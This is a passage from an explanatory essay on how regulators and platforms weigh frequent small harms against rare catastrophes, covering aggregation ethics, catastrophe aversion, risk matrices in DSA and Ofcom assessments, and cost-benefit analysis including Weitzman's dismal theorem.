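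1. It is better for one person to die than for 5 million people each to run a 1-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better for those 5 million people each to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for 24 hours.
3. Therefore, it is better for one person to die than for 5 million people to have that headache.

The first premise looks sound because the risk would kill five people on average. The second is plausible because people happily drive to a pharmacy for painkillers, even though driving is slightly dangerous.

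An opponent of aggregation can assess a risk either ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by what eventually happens to each person. Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Ex ante, each of the 5 million people has only a tiny risk to complain about, and each may be glad to accept it to avoid a day of pain. But someone will almost certainly die (the chance is over 99 per cent), and ex post, that person's complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about a headache. The ex post approach would therefore forbid the risk, along with many ordinary activities, such as air travel, that give millions of people a modest benefit and eventually kill someone.

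The ex ante approach is more practical, but an opponent who uses it to reject Norcross's first premise must accept implausible conclusions. It implies that we should save one person from certain death rather than protect 5 million people from a 1-in-a-million risk, because the one has a stronger complaint than any of the others, even though five of them can be expected to die as a result. The verdict can also change because someone learns more. If a blood test revealed which five people the risk would kill, their complaints would become overwhelming, so a regulator who wanted to proceed would have a reason not to run the test. Joe Horton argues in *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017) that minimising the strongest individual complaint has implausible results in some cases of risk, whether one applies the principle ex ante or ex post, and he takes this as a reason to reject the principle.

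The choice between the two approaches reverses the order of Harm A and Harm B. Suppose the danger in B is spread evenly over the EU's roughly 450 million people. Each person's yearly chance of dying in the catastrophe is

1/1,000 × 250,000 ÷ 450,000,000 ≈ 1 in 1.8 million.

With 40 years of life at stake, that is an expected loss of about 12 minutes a year, while a minor in Harm A loses 17.5 hours. Ex ante, the minors have by far the stronger complaint, so A takes priority. Ex post, each victim of B loses 40 years. Even multiplied by the 1-in-1,000 chance that there are any victims, each victim's complaint is worth about 350 hours, 20 times a minor's loss.

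Adding up life-years avoids this reversal, since the two harms have the same expected total however the risk is spread. This helps a regulator that must give consistent reasons for its decisions, but it doesn't answer Jones's complaint about his hour of electric shocks.

### One loss of many lives or many separate losses

Even full aggregation does not determine whether 250,000 deaths in one event are worse than the same number spread over many years. Economists call a preference for the spread-out deaths catastrophe aversion. More exactly, if two distributions of deaths have the same average but one is a stretched version of the other, a catastrophe-averse person prefers the less variable one and a catastrophe-accepting person prefers the more variable one.

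Neither preference is obviously irrational. Rheinberger and Treich give the example of the US president and vice president, who fly separately so that one crash cannot kill both. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four should fly together. If one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, each member has the same chance of survival either way, but flying together ensures that no survivor is left to grieve.

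Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that catastrophe aversion conflicts with fairness. Suppose two workers have an average risk of death p, with one at p + d and the other at p − d. If their risks are independent, the chance that both die is

(p + d) × (p − d) = p² − d².

If two people face independent risks of death with a fixed average, the chance that both die is highest when their risks are equal. With risks of 15 and 5 per cent, that chance is 0.75 per cent. With 10 per cent each, it is 1 per cent. The chance that neither dies rises by the same amount, from 80.75 to 81 per cent, so the average number of deaths stays at 0.2. Anyone who prefers equal risks because they are fairer must also accept a greater chance that both people die.

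Keeney's proof assumes that the risks are independent, but the deaths in Harm B are not. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) drop that assumption in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. In their example, one person has a 1/2 risk of dying and another has a 1/4 risk, with a 1/8 chance that both die. If both people's risks are changed to 3/8, the chance that both die can stay at 1/8, rise to 3/8 or fall to zero, depending on how the two deaths are linked. A regulator can therefore make risks fairer without making a catastrophe more likely if it also weakens the link, for example by preventing hospitals from all depending on the same AI model.

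In 1975 the NRC wrote that the public seemed to accept far more harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones. Most later surveys suggest the opposite. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. In one study, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident with the same number in separate accidents. Sixty-seven per cent thought the separate accidents were worse, and 20 per cent thought the single accident was. In Sweden, members of the public preferred avoiding frequent single-death accidents, but public administrators were evenly divided.

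There are also exceptions. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton and colleagues asked whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person out of 100 or expose all 100 to an independent 1-in-100 risk. Of 118 respondents, 100 approved of the sacrifice, but in a later replication 42 of 53 preferred the shared risk. A survey about electricity generation found aversion to nuclear disasters, whereas one about road accidents found acceptance. People may fear a reactor more than an equally deadly road because they have no control over the reactor.

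Changing only the wording can reverse people's preference between a certain outcome and a gamble. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the descriptions gave the number of lives saved, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the descriptions gave the number of deaths, 78 per cent preferred the gamble, although the outcomes were identical.

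Some of the apparent preference for risking catastrophe is probably a preference for fairness. In another study, 53 people were asked to distribute a scarce serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. They could give everyone an equal dose, leaving each with a 10 per cent risk of death, or give it all to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5 per cent risk and the southerners with 15 per cent. Both options would lead to ten deaths on average. All but one respondent chose equal doses. That option has the wider spread of possible death tolls, but the spread was hardly their reason for choosing it.

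Another explanation is that people cannot feel the difference between very large numbers of deaths. If so, their answers reflect a limit of imagination more than a moral view, and a regulator has little reason to follow them. Rheinberger and Treich also caution that the surveys are hypothetical and that most involve fewer than 1,000 people at risk. The surveys are therefore weak evidence of how the public would want regulators to treat a risk of 250,000 deaths. Some European countries do set stricter limits on accidents that could kill many people.

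The surveys also cover only deaths. Cass Sunstein argues that losing 200 million Americans would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200, because most of the country would be gone. That is a reason to count damage other than deaths. If the catastrophe in Harm B also overwhelmed hospitals and cost the survivors 5 million healthy life-years, its expected loss would rise from 10,000 to 15,000 life-years a year. It would then rank above Harm A even for a regulator with no preference about whether people die together or apart.

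## Likelihood-times-severity scores and risk matrices

After estimating a harm's probability and severity, an assessor usually sorts each estimate into a category, such as "unlikely" or "severe", and reads the rating or colour from the matching cell of a risk matrix. Many assessors also number the categories and multiply the numbers to get a score. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, mentions uses as different as terrorism analysis and highway construction, and says national and international standards helped spread the method.

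### How platforms score their risks

In its DSA risk assessment report, X (2025) divides severity into scope (how grave the harm is, especially for vulnerable groups), scale (how many EU users the content reaches) and remediability (whether anyone can restore the victims to their earlier state). It then combines severity with probability to get the inherent risk.

| | Public health and well-being | Gender-based violence |
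|---|---|---|
| Probability | Possible | Likely |
| Scope | Very high | Very high |
| Scale | High | Low to moderate |
| Remediability | Possibly remediable | Possibly remediable to not remediable |
| Severity | High | High |
| Inherent risk | Medium | High |

Both harms have high severity, so the difference in inherent risk comes from the probability category. X chose "possible" for public health because it had found no clear link between the rule-breaking content it acted on and users' health. This reason reflects doubt about whether the content does any harm. If it does, the harm happens every day, and "possible" is a poor description of its frequency.

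The published report leaves blank the numbers of user reports and enforcement actions behind these ratings, so readers cannot check them. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, reviewed three years of reports on five platforms. Its *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* criticizes the platforms for not explaining which metrics and benchmarks they used to assess severity and likelihood. The group also found that X gives no criteria for sorting its risks into three priority tiers.

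Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) applies a similar method to 42 risks. Severity depends on how many people a risk could affect and whether its effects can be reversed. Google gives severity more weight than probability, so a severe but improbable risk ranks above a mild but probable one. Tim Bernard's *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (2024) reports that after Google's first assessment, the auditor EY recommended keeping better records of the reasons for each score so that auditors could repeat the scoring. Google promised to explain its scoring better in 2025, but that year's methodology chapter still omits the weights and the boundaries between categories.

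The two companies' scope ratings also measure different quantities, because "scope" means gravity in X's report and the number of people affected in Google's.

Google's definition of probability can also cause widespread harms to be double counted. The definition includes frequency, such as the prevalence of violating content and the volume of cases, so a harm that affects millions of people can score highly on probability because it is frequent and again on severity because it affects so many. The extra weight on severity may offset this double counting when the harm is compared with a catastrophe, but the size of the offset can't be calculated without knowing the weights.

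Meta's first report on Facebook scored 122 risks in 19 "problem areas", before and after safeguards. *Beyond Disinformation*, an article in Tech Policy Press, observes that the list of risks is either well hidden in the report or missing from the published version. Most problem areas correspond to Meta's own content rules, and Bernard found that the report omitted or barely mentioned excessive use and sleep disruption. A platform using Meta's list might never have scored Harm A.

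Ratings also depend on how many separate risks a harm is divided into. If a platform divided Harm A among ten features of its app, each would account for 1,000 lost life-years a year and might be rated moderate. The total would still be 10,000 life-years a year, but readers could not calculate it from ten moderate ratings.

### Ofcom's table and the formats in the Code

The UK's Online Safety Act requires online services to assess the risk of illegal content. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) asks them to rate the risk of each of 18 kinds, including terrorism, fraud and intimate image abuse, as high, medium, low or negligible. Some of the safety measures Ofcom recommends apply only to services with a medium or high risk.

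Ofcom's table describes likelihood in words rather than percentages. A service on which users post content checks how many of Ofcom's listed risk factors it has, such as livestreaming or encrypted messaging, and considers evidence such as user complaints. Impact depends on how badly the content hurts people and how many it could reach. Having more than 7 million monthly UK users points towards high impact, and having between 700,000 and 7 million points towards medium. Ofcom adds that user numbers alone are not necessarily a strong indicator, and that severe harm can justify a high rating even if few people suffer it.

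This guidance covers only illegal content, so neither Harm A nor Harm B fits it exactly, but its rules for rare and severe harms are still useful here. If likelihood and impact point in different directions, the service must form an overall judgement, and if the evidence is inconclusive, Ofcom expects it to choose the higher level. This would favour a high rating for a harm like B. But a service may also rate a harm as negligible if its evidence shows that the harm is impossible or "extremely unlikely", whatever the potential impact. The table gives no threshold for "extremely unlikely", so assessors could rate the same 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster as high because of its impact or negligible because of its odds.

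Ofcom normally requires comprehensive evidence for a negligible rating when a service has relevant risk factors, and the law firm Wiggin reports that Ofcom does not accept "negligible" as a default. A few years without a catastrophe would not be comprehensive evidence.

For AI models, Measure 3.4 of the Code of Practice lets providers choose the format of a risk estimate. A provider could call Harm B "moderate", place it in a matrix cell marked "unlikely" and "very severe", or give a probability distribution over possible losses. The word "moderate" doesn't show whether the harm is common and mild or rare and severe. The cell shows that it is rare and severe, but not how rare or how severe. Only the distribution gives enough information to calculate the expected harm.

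### Harm A and Harm B on a five-by-five grid

The grid below is hypothetical, as are the two harms. It has two severity scales, one for the loss per person and one for the total loss, because the choice between them affects the result.

| Score | Likelihood in a year | Life-years lost per person | Total life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Below 0.01 | Below 50 |
| 2 | 1–10% | 0.01–0.1 | 50–500 |
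| 3 | 10–50% | 0.1–1 | 500–5,000 |
| 4 | 50–90% | 1–10 | 5,000–50,000 |
| 5 | Above 90% | Above 10 | Above 50,000 |

Harm A is almost certain, so its likelihood score is 5. Each person affected loses 0.002 life-years, for a total of 10,000. Harm B has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring each year. If it occurs, each victim loses 40 life-years, for a total of 10 million.

Harm A, severity per person: 5 × 1 = 5

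Harm A, total severity: 5 × 4 = 20

Harm B, either version: 1 × 5 = 5

If scores of 15 or more are red, 5 to 14 yellow and the rest green, an assessor who uses total severity would rate Harm A red and Harm B yellow. A company that dealt with red risks first would address A before B, even though the two harms have the same expected loss.

The scores are misleading because the category numbers are only ranks. A likelihood score of 5 means more likely than a score of 4, but not necessarily five times as likely as a score of 1. Harm A is about 1,000 times as likely as Harm B, but its likelihood score is only five times as high. Harm B's total loss is 1,000 times as large as A's, but its severity score is only 1.25 times as high. Multiplying the scores therefore gives A a risk score four times as high as B's, although their expected losses are equal.

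When severity is scored per person, the two harms tie at 5 only by coincidence. If each minor lost a hundredth as much sleep, Harm A would still score 5, although its expected loss would fall to 100 life-years a year. If instead Harm B's probability rose to just under 1 in 100, Harm B would still score 5, although its expected loss would be almost ten times Harm A's.

### Adding orders of magnitude

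A different kind of scale repairs the example. On an order-of-magnitude scale, each step up means ten times as much, and the score is the power of ten, or base-10 logarithm. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the assessor adds the scores:

log(expected harm) = log(probability) + log(severity)

Harm A has a probability of about 1 (10^0) and a total loss of 10^4 life-years. Harm B has a probability of 10^−3 and a total loss of 10^7 life-years.

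Harm A: 0 + 4 = 4

Harm B: −3 + 7 = 4

Both results mean 10^4, or 10,000 expected life-years a year. An assessor could avoid negative numbers by adding 7 to every likelihood score, which would give both harms a score of 11.

This method also gives Harm A the same total score whether it is counted as one large yearly loss or as millions of small ones. Counted as 5 million separate events, it has a frequency score of about 6.7 and a severity score of about −2.7, which still add up to 4. On the five-by-five grid, the same change in counting moved Harm A's score from 20 to 5.

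If the assessor rounds both scores to whole numbers, each can be off by half a step, so their sum can be off by a full step, which is a factor of ten. Two harms with the same sum could then differ almost a hundredfold. Keeping one decimal place avoids most of this error.

The repair corrects the arithmetic but doesn't supply better data. An assessor who can't tell whether Harm B's probability is 10^−3 or 10^−5 doesn't know whether its score is 4 or 2. With the five-by-five grid, the assessor doesn't have to choose between them, because both probabilities fall in the same category. A score of 4 also doesn't distinguish a steady loss of 10,000 life-years a year from a loss of 10 million at once. An assessor can see that difference only by keeping the whole range of possible losses.

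### What a consistent matrix cannot colour red

Cox asked when the colours of a matrix agree with what he calls quantitative risk, which is probability multiplied by consequence. He set three conditions:

- *Weak consistency:* every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- *Betweenness:* a risk that grows in both probability and severity cannot go straight from green to red without passing through a cell of another colour.
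- *Consistent colouring:* risks of the same size have the same colour, as far as the grid allows.

Cox proves in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that weak consistency alone rules out red cells in the lowest likelihood category and the lowest severity category, provided that the corner with the lowest likelihood and severity is green and the opposite corner is red.

In the five-by-five grid, the lowest likelihood category goes down to zero, so Harm B's cell also contains an equally deadly catastrophe with a probability of one in a billion and an expected loss of only 0.01 life-years a year. The green corner cell contains risks with expected losses of almost 0.5 life-years a year, such as a chance of just under 1 per cent of losing just under 50 life-years. If Harm B's cell were red, some red risks would therefore be smaller than some green ones.

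On a consistent version of this grid, Harm B can therefore never be red, however many people it might kill. If severity means loss per person, Harm A can never be red either, however many minors lose sleep, because it is in the lowest severity category. A designer can avoid this by extending the scales. If the lowest likelihood category were "below 1 in a million", Harm B would be several categories above it and could be red. A grid built for everyday hazards, with "below 1%" as its lowest likelihood category, is unsuitable for catastrophes.

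Cox also proves that a red cell and a green cell cannot share an edge. Expected harm rises along the shared edge, so a red risk near the low end of that edge would be smaller than a green risk near the high end. The matrix therefore needs other colours in between, which leaves fewer cells to mark risks as clearly high or low. According to Cox, typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent.

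One cause is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. The problem is worst in an open-ended top category. If a matrix for oil companies puts every loss above $20 million in its highest category, a loss of $21 million scores the same as one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo blowout of 2010 cost BP. Likewise, for Harm B, a disaster with 60,000 lost life-years and one with 10 million would get the same severity rating.

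A regulator averse to catastrophes might deliberately give severity more weight than expected harm would, as Google does. It would then have no reason to accept Cox's benchmark, that colours should follow expected harm. But it would need to state how much extra weight it gives to severity, and a grid whose categories are ranks still could not apply that weight accurately.

### Why a coin toss can do better

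Cox found that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe risks tend to be less likely. In such cases, a matrix can rank risks correctly less often than random choice would.

A two-by-two matrix is enough to show how. Probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and "high" means above 0.5. A risk is "medium" if only one is high and "low" if neither is. In one group of risks, probability and severity always add up to 0.75.

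| Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

In this group, every medium risk has an expected harm below 0.125, and every low risk has an expected harm of at least 0.125. The matrix therefore wrongly ranks every medium risk above every low one, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time.

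The example is contrived, and a matrix will not perform this badly for every set of negatively correlated risks. But such correlations are common because many organisations face a mixture of frequent small losses and rare large ones, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) points out in its explanation of Cox's theorem. Any assessor who rates disinformation and bioweapons on the same grid faces this mixture. Doubling Harm B's probability to 1 in 500 would make its expected loss twice as large as Harm A's, but the five-by-five grid would still give A a score of 20 and B a score of 5 on total severity.

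### Rankings that depend on the numbering

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel argued in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2013) that the ranking can also change with arbitrary choices of scale. One such choice is whether 5 or 1 stands for the worst category. Suppose a third risk, Harm C, is in the middle category for both likelihood and severity. With 5 as the worst, it outranks Harm B:

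Harm C: 3 × 3 = 9

Harm B: 1 × 5 = 5

If 1 is the worst score instead, a lower product means a bigger risk. Harm C still scores 3 × 3 = 9, and Harm B scores 5 × 1 = 5, so B now ranks above C even though neither harm has changed.

Moving the category boundaries can matter as much. If the likelihood categories were "below 0.001%", "0.001–0.01%", "0.01–0.5%", "0.5–10%" and "above 10%", Harm B would have a likelihood score of 3 and a total score of 15, which would make it red instead of yellow. According to JPT, a journal for petroleum engineers, there is no scientific method for choosing the boundaries, and many practitioners take them from their company's guidance.

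The colours are often inconsistent too. Most of the papers discussed in the JPT article assigned them illogically, and some red cells contained smaller risks than some yellow ones. In the five-by-five grid, a 91 per cent chance of losing 501 life-years is also red, with a score of 5 × 3 = 15, while a 0.99 per cent chance of losing 49,900 is green, with a score of 1 × 4 = 4. Yet the green risk has the larger expected loss, at 494 life-years compared with 456.

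### What matrices are good for

Matrices remain popular for understandable reasons. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises them but acknowledges that they are simple, that people understand traffic-light colours at once, and that practitioners favour them when data are scarce. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) defends them mainly as an aid to group discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. He says a matrix keeps a workshop on track, draws attention to the main risks and presents complicated information concisely.

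This defence is reasonable when managers in a meeting disagree about a risk and need to find out why. One may be thinking of the number of victims and another of how badly each would suffer, and trying to agree on a cell could reveal that. But Talbot also accepts many of Cox's criticisms, and warns that inexperienced or biased users, or people with an agenda, can produce misleading ratings. A platform that scores its own harms has an interest in low ratings. Ratings under these laws also affect decisions after the discussion, since X uses its tiers to set priorities and a service's rating helps determine which of Ofcom's measures apply to it.

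There is also little evidence that matrices improve decisions. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested this. His results are mathematical, so they show how matrices can fail but not how often real assessors choose worse with a matrix than without one. Ofcom seems aware of the danger, because it tells services not to apply its table mechanically and gives worked examples to guide their judgement.

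A matrix can still serve as a screen if the assessor checks the largest expected harm that a cell could contain. In the lowest corner of the five-by-five grid, that is 1 per cent of 50 life-years, or half a life-year a year, so an assessor can safely set aside anything that belongs there. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* follows a similar principle in stating that appropriate measures will often require state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. The assessor cannot set aside Harm B based on its cell, because its severity category has no upper limit, and would have to go back to the underlying estimates of probability and loss.

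## Cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic and irreversible risks

A regulator who has estimates of probability and loss can skip the coloured grid and ask whether a safeguard is worth its price. Cost-benefit analysis puts both the harm a measure would prevent and the cost of the measure into money, and favours the measure if it prevents more than it costs. Suppose a healthy life-year is worth €100,000. Harm A and Harm B each take 10,000 expected life-years a year, so each costs

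10,000 × €100,000 = €1 billion a year.

A measure that halves either harm is worth €500 million a year. A gentler feed that would halve the sleep loss in Harm A for €300 million passes the cost-benefit test, and so does a €300 million safeguard that would halve the probability of Harm B. The calculation is the same whether the losses come every night or once in a thousand years.

The expected cost of Harm B is much less certain than it looks. The catastrophe would cost €1 trillion, but its annual probability could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the range used earlier for estimates made without past cases.

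| Yearly probability of Harm B | Expected cost a year | Value of halving it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | €10 million | €5 million |
| 1 in 3,160 (median of the range) | €316 million | €158 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | €1 billion | €500 million |
| 1 in 690 (mean of the range) | €1.45 billion | €723 million |
| 1 in 100 | €10 billion | €5 billion |

The €300 million safeguard passes the cost-benefit test at the mean estimate, which is the right one for calculating expected harm, but fails at the median. The analysis of harm A also depends on an uncertain estimate. If each minor loses only a tenth as much as assumed, the harm costs €100 million a year and the gentler feed is not worth its cost. But researchers can run larger experiments on sleep to refine that estimate, whereas the probability of B may stay uncertain until the catastrophe happens.

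The table also assumes that the catastrophe kills 250,000 people and no more. If there is no firm limit on the harm it could cause, the expected cost may have no definite value.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) inferred from 22 climate studies and some further assumptions that, if greenhouse gases doubled, there might be a 5 per cent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of warming above 20°C. He called these numbers "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". His argument relies on their being crude, because the less an assessor knows about the worst outcomes, the more those outcomes can affect the result of the analysis.

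One part of the argument is the utility function, a formula that converts consumption into well-being. A common choice is

utility = c^(1 − η) ÷ (1 − η),

where c is consumption as a share of today's and η (eta) measures risk aversion, or how steeply well-being falls as people get poorer. If η is 2, utility is simply −1/c. A fall in consumption to a tenth of today's level then costs 9 units of utility, a fall to a hundredth costs 99, and there is no limit to the loss as consumption approaches zero.

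The other part is a heavy tail. If an assessor knew the exact spread of a bell curve, its most extreme outcomes would have a negligible probability. In practice the assessor must estimate the spread from limited observations, hardly any of which are disasters. Allowing for the chance that the true spread is larger than it seems turns the bell curve into a distribution with the same general shape but much heavier tails. More data makes the tails thinner, but they always remain heavier than the original curve's.

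The invented example below shows the effect of combining unlimited losses with a heavy tail. Each step is ten times less likely than the one before in the heavy tail, and a hundred times less likely in the thinner tail.

| Consumption falls to | Utility lost | Expected loss, heavy tail | Expected loss, thinner tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 9 × 1/1,000 = 0.009 | 9 × 1/1,000 = 0.009 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 99 × 1/10,000 = 0.0099 | 99 × 1/100,000 = 0.00099 |
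| 1/1,000 | 999 | 999 × 1/100,000 = 0.00999 | 999 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.0000999 |

With the thinner tail, the expected losses total about 0.01 however many steps the assessor includes, but with the heavy tail each further step adds about another 0.01, so the total grows without limit.

Weitzman proved that, in his model, there is no upper limit to the amount of consumption people would give up today for one more guaranteed unit in the distant future. This result, called the dismal theorem, holds because as disasters get worse, their probability shrinks more slowly than the damage grows.

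No society can pay an infinite price, so Weitzman added a floor below which consumption cannot fall without the end of civilisation. He set the floor by asking how much consumption people would trade for a lower risk of that end, much as economists do for the value of a statistical life. Suppose the answer, per person, is 1,000 times current consumption. If η is 2, utility becomes 1,001 − 1/c, which is 1,000 today and zero at the floor. A 0.5 per cent chance of losing everything costs

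0.005 × 1,000 = 5 units.

Giving up five-sixths of all consumption also lowers utility by 5 units, since 1/c rises from 1 to 6. Society should therefore be willing to pay up to 83 per cent of its consumption to remove the risk. If civilisation is worth only 100 times current consumption, the same calculation gives 33 per cent. The floor removes the infinity, but the answer now depends on the value of civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure.

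### When the theorem fails

The economist William Nordhaus replied within months. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later draft, Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, reduces them to a simple inequality. Let k describe how quickly the probability of very low consumption shrinks, with a small k meaning a heavier tail. Expected utility is finite if

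2 + k − η > 0.

If η is 2.5 and k is 1.5, the left side is 1 and the expected loss is finite. If η is 3.5 and k is 1, the left side is −0.5 and the expected loss is infinite. A heavy tail therefore makes the expected loss infinite only if the tail is very heavy or people are very averse to risk, and in either case utility must also fall without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Nordhaus estimated how heavy real tails are from data on falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He calculated that, with a tail about that heavy, the quantity in the dismal theorem would be infinite in his model only if η were at least 4, which he thought was higher than the values people normally show.

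That is less reassuring than it sounds, because research in finance and macroeconomics puts η between 2 and 5, or even higher, according to Martin and Pindyck (2015) in *Averting Catastrophes*. The tail in Nordhaus's data was also heavier for falls in output of more than 70 per cent, so an η of about 3.4 would be enough. And each of those countries collapsed while most of the world could still trade with it and send aid, whereas an engineered pandemic might leave no country able to do so.

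Nordhaus's stronger point is that the theorem does not include policies. If no defence could stop the largest asteroids, they would be no reason to prefer one defence programme to another, however large the expected loss. Rare outcomes matter only if they change the decision. He suggests testing this on a building code that keeps houses away from a fault line. The regulator first plans for the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then for the worst in 1,000 years, and so on. The regulator can ignore anything rarer if the required distance soon stops growing, but no distance is enough if it grows at every step.

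A regulator could apply the same test to Harm B. Suppose that, from 250,000 deaths up to 2.5 billion, a pandemic ten times as deadly is a tenth as likely. Each of the five sizes then has an expected cost of €1 billion a year, so the total is €5 billion instead of €1 billion. If each size were a hundredth as likely as the one before, the total would be €1.11 billion. The expected cost can't be infinite because the world's population is finite, but the assumed probabilities of the larger pandemics still change the value of a safeguard by a factor of more than four.

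Weitzman had anticipated this kind of answer, writing that a cap on losses removes the infinity but leaves a large number that depends on where the analyst puts the cap. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the simple basic ideas than to the particulars. Nordhaus's inequality is a good reason not to abandon cost-benefit analysis for every frightening risk, but it doesn't justify leaving out the tail because the numbers there are poor.

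### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If utility fell without limit as consumption approached zero, even extremely improbable disasters would dominate public spending. Nordhaus imagines that deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under this assumption, society should pay even if the chance of impact were 10^−20 or 10^−1,000,000. The same reasoning would justify spending the whole budget to prevent any disaster that could reduce consumption to zero, unless the disaster were proved impossible.

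A regulator might respond by ignoring every probability below some cutoff, such as 1 in a million. Weitzman objects that any such cutoff is arbitrary. Whether a risk falls below the cutoff would also depend on how the assessor describes it. If a catastrophe could happen in 10,000 ways, each with a 1-in-10-million chance, every one would fall below the cutoff, but their combined probability would be 1 in 1,000, the same as Harm B's.

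The cutoff is unnecessary if the loss has a sensible limit. Suppose an event killed all 8 billion people alive, each with 40 healthy years left.

8 billion × 40 × €100,000 = €32 quadrillion

At a probability of one in a billion a year, this event would have an expected cost of €32 million a year, about a thirtieth of the cost of Harm A. If the analyst also counts a million future people who would never be born for each person alive, and values their lives in the same way, the expected cost rises to about €32 trillion a year, more than the EU's annual output. A tiny probability dominates the calculation only when the analyst counts an extremely large loss.

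Harm B has a chance of about 10 per cent a century, so the objection to tiny probabilities hardly applies to it. Some safeguards also create remote dangers. For example, there is a very small chance that delaying an AI model would delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. An analyst who counts the remote disasters a safeguard might prevent also has to count the ones it might cause.

Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often count benefits to future people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think this approach is too demanding for a democratic government, because it could require extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in the risk of extinction, and most voters would refuse. They argue that governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis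 that counts only the present generation already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes.

Their case starts from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years: a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Treating these risks as independent gives a combined risk of

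1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent.

If the risk is spread evenly, the chance of one of these catastrophes is about 1.85 per cent a decade. Shulman and Thornley assume that each would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people. On that assumption, an American's average chance of dying in one during the next decade is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

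When risks are that high, even expensive measures can pass a cost-benefit test. A programme that lowered the risk over the decade from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would save about 340,000 American lives on average. At the earlier value of $8 million per life, that benefit would be worth around $2.7 trillion.

The analysis depends on uncertain inputs. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative, and acknowledge that some researchers doubt whether the smoke from a nuclear war would cause a worldwide famine. A programme's effect on the risk is also a guess. But if the risk were a hundred times lower and the programme still removed a tenth of it, the benefit would be $27 billion, enough to pay for a good deal of vaccine research and laboratory security. Their conclusion therefore holds despite large errors when measures are cheap, but becomes doubtful when they are very expensive.

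### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Martin and Pindyck show that a government should not necessarily adopt every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Preventing a major catastrophe can cost enough to make everyone noticeably poorer, and the poorer people are, the more each further expense hurts them.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at some future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption at that date, so both together would cut it to a quarter. Preventing either one costs 35 per cent of consumption today and at the future date. With η at 2, total well-being is the sum of −1/c at the two dates, where c is consumption.

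| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would give up 40 per cent of its consumption to prevent either catastrophe, and each project costs only 35 per cent, so each passes a cost-benefit test when judged separately. Yet the best choice is to prevent exactly one, because after paying for the first project, society would give up only 33 per cent of what remains for the second. Each catastrophe also makes preventing the other more valuable. If only one existed, preventing it would be worth 33 per cent of consumption instead of 40, because without the other threat society would expect to be richer and better able to bear the loss.

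Choosing the most valuable project first can lead to the wrong set of projects. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. If society can prevent only one, preventing the first is best. Preventing all three is better still, but the best choice is to prevent the second and third and accept the first. Preventing many small catastrophes can also use up so much consumption that preventing a large one is no longer worth the cost.

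The simple rule works if well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption (η = 1), and regulators can then assess each project separately. It also works well when the projects are few and small. The EU's yearly output is about €18 trillion, so a €500 million measure against Harm A or Harm B would cost about 0.003 per cent of it. A regulator could approve many such measures before they noticeably raised one another's costs. The warning applies to programmes costing several per cent of national output, or to very long lists of smaller ones.

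### Waiting when a decision cannot be undone

Regulators can often wait and learn more, rather than having to choose between acting now and never acting. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a plain comparison of expected costs and benefits is biased in favour of irreversible choices, because it ignores what people could learn by waiting. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

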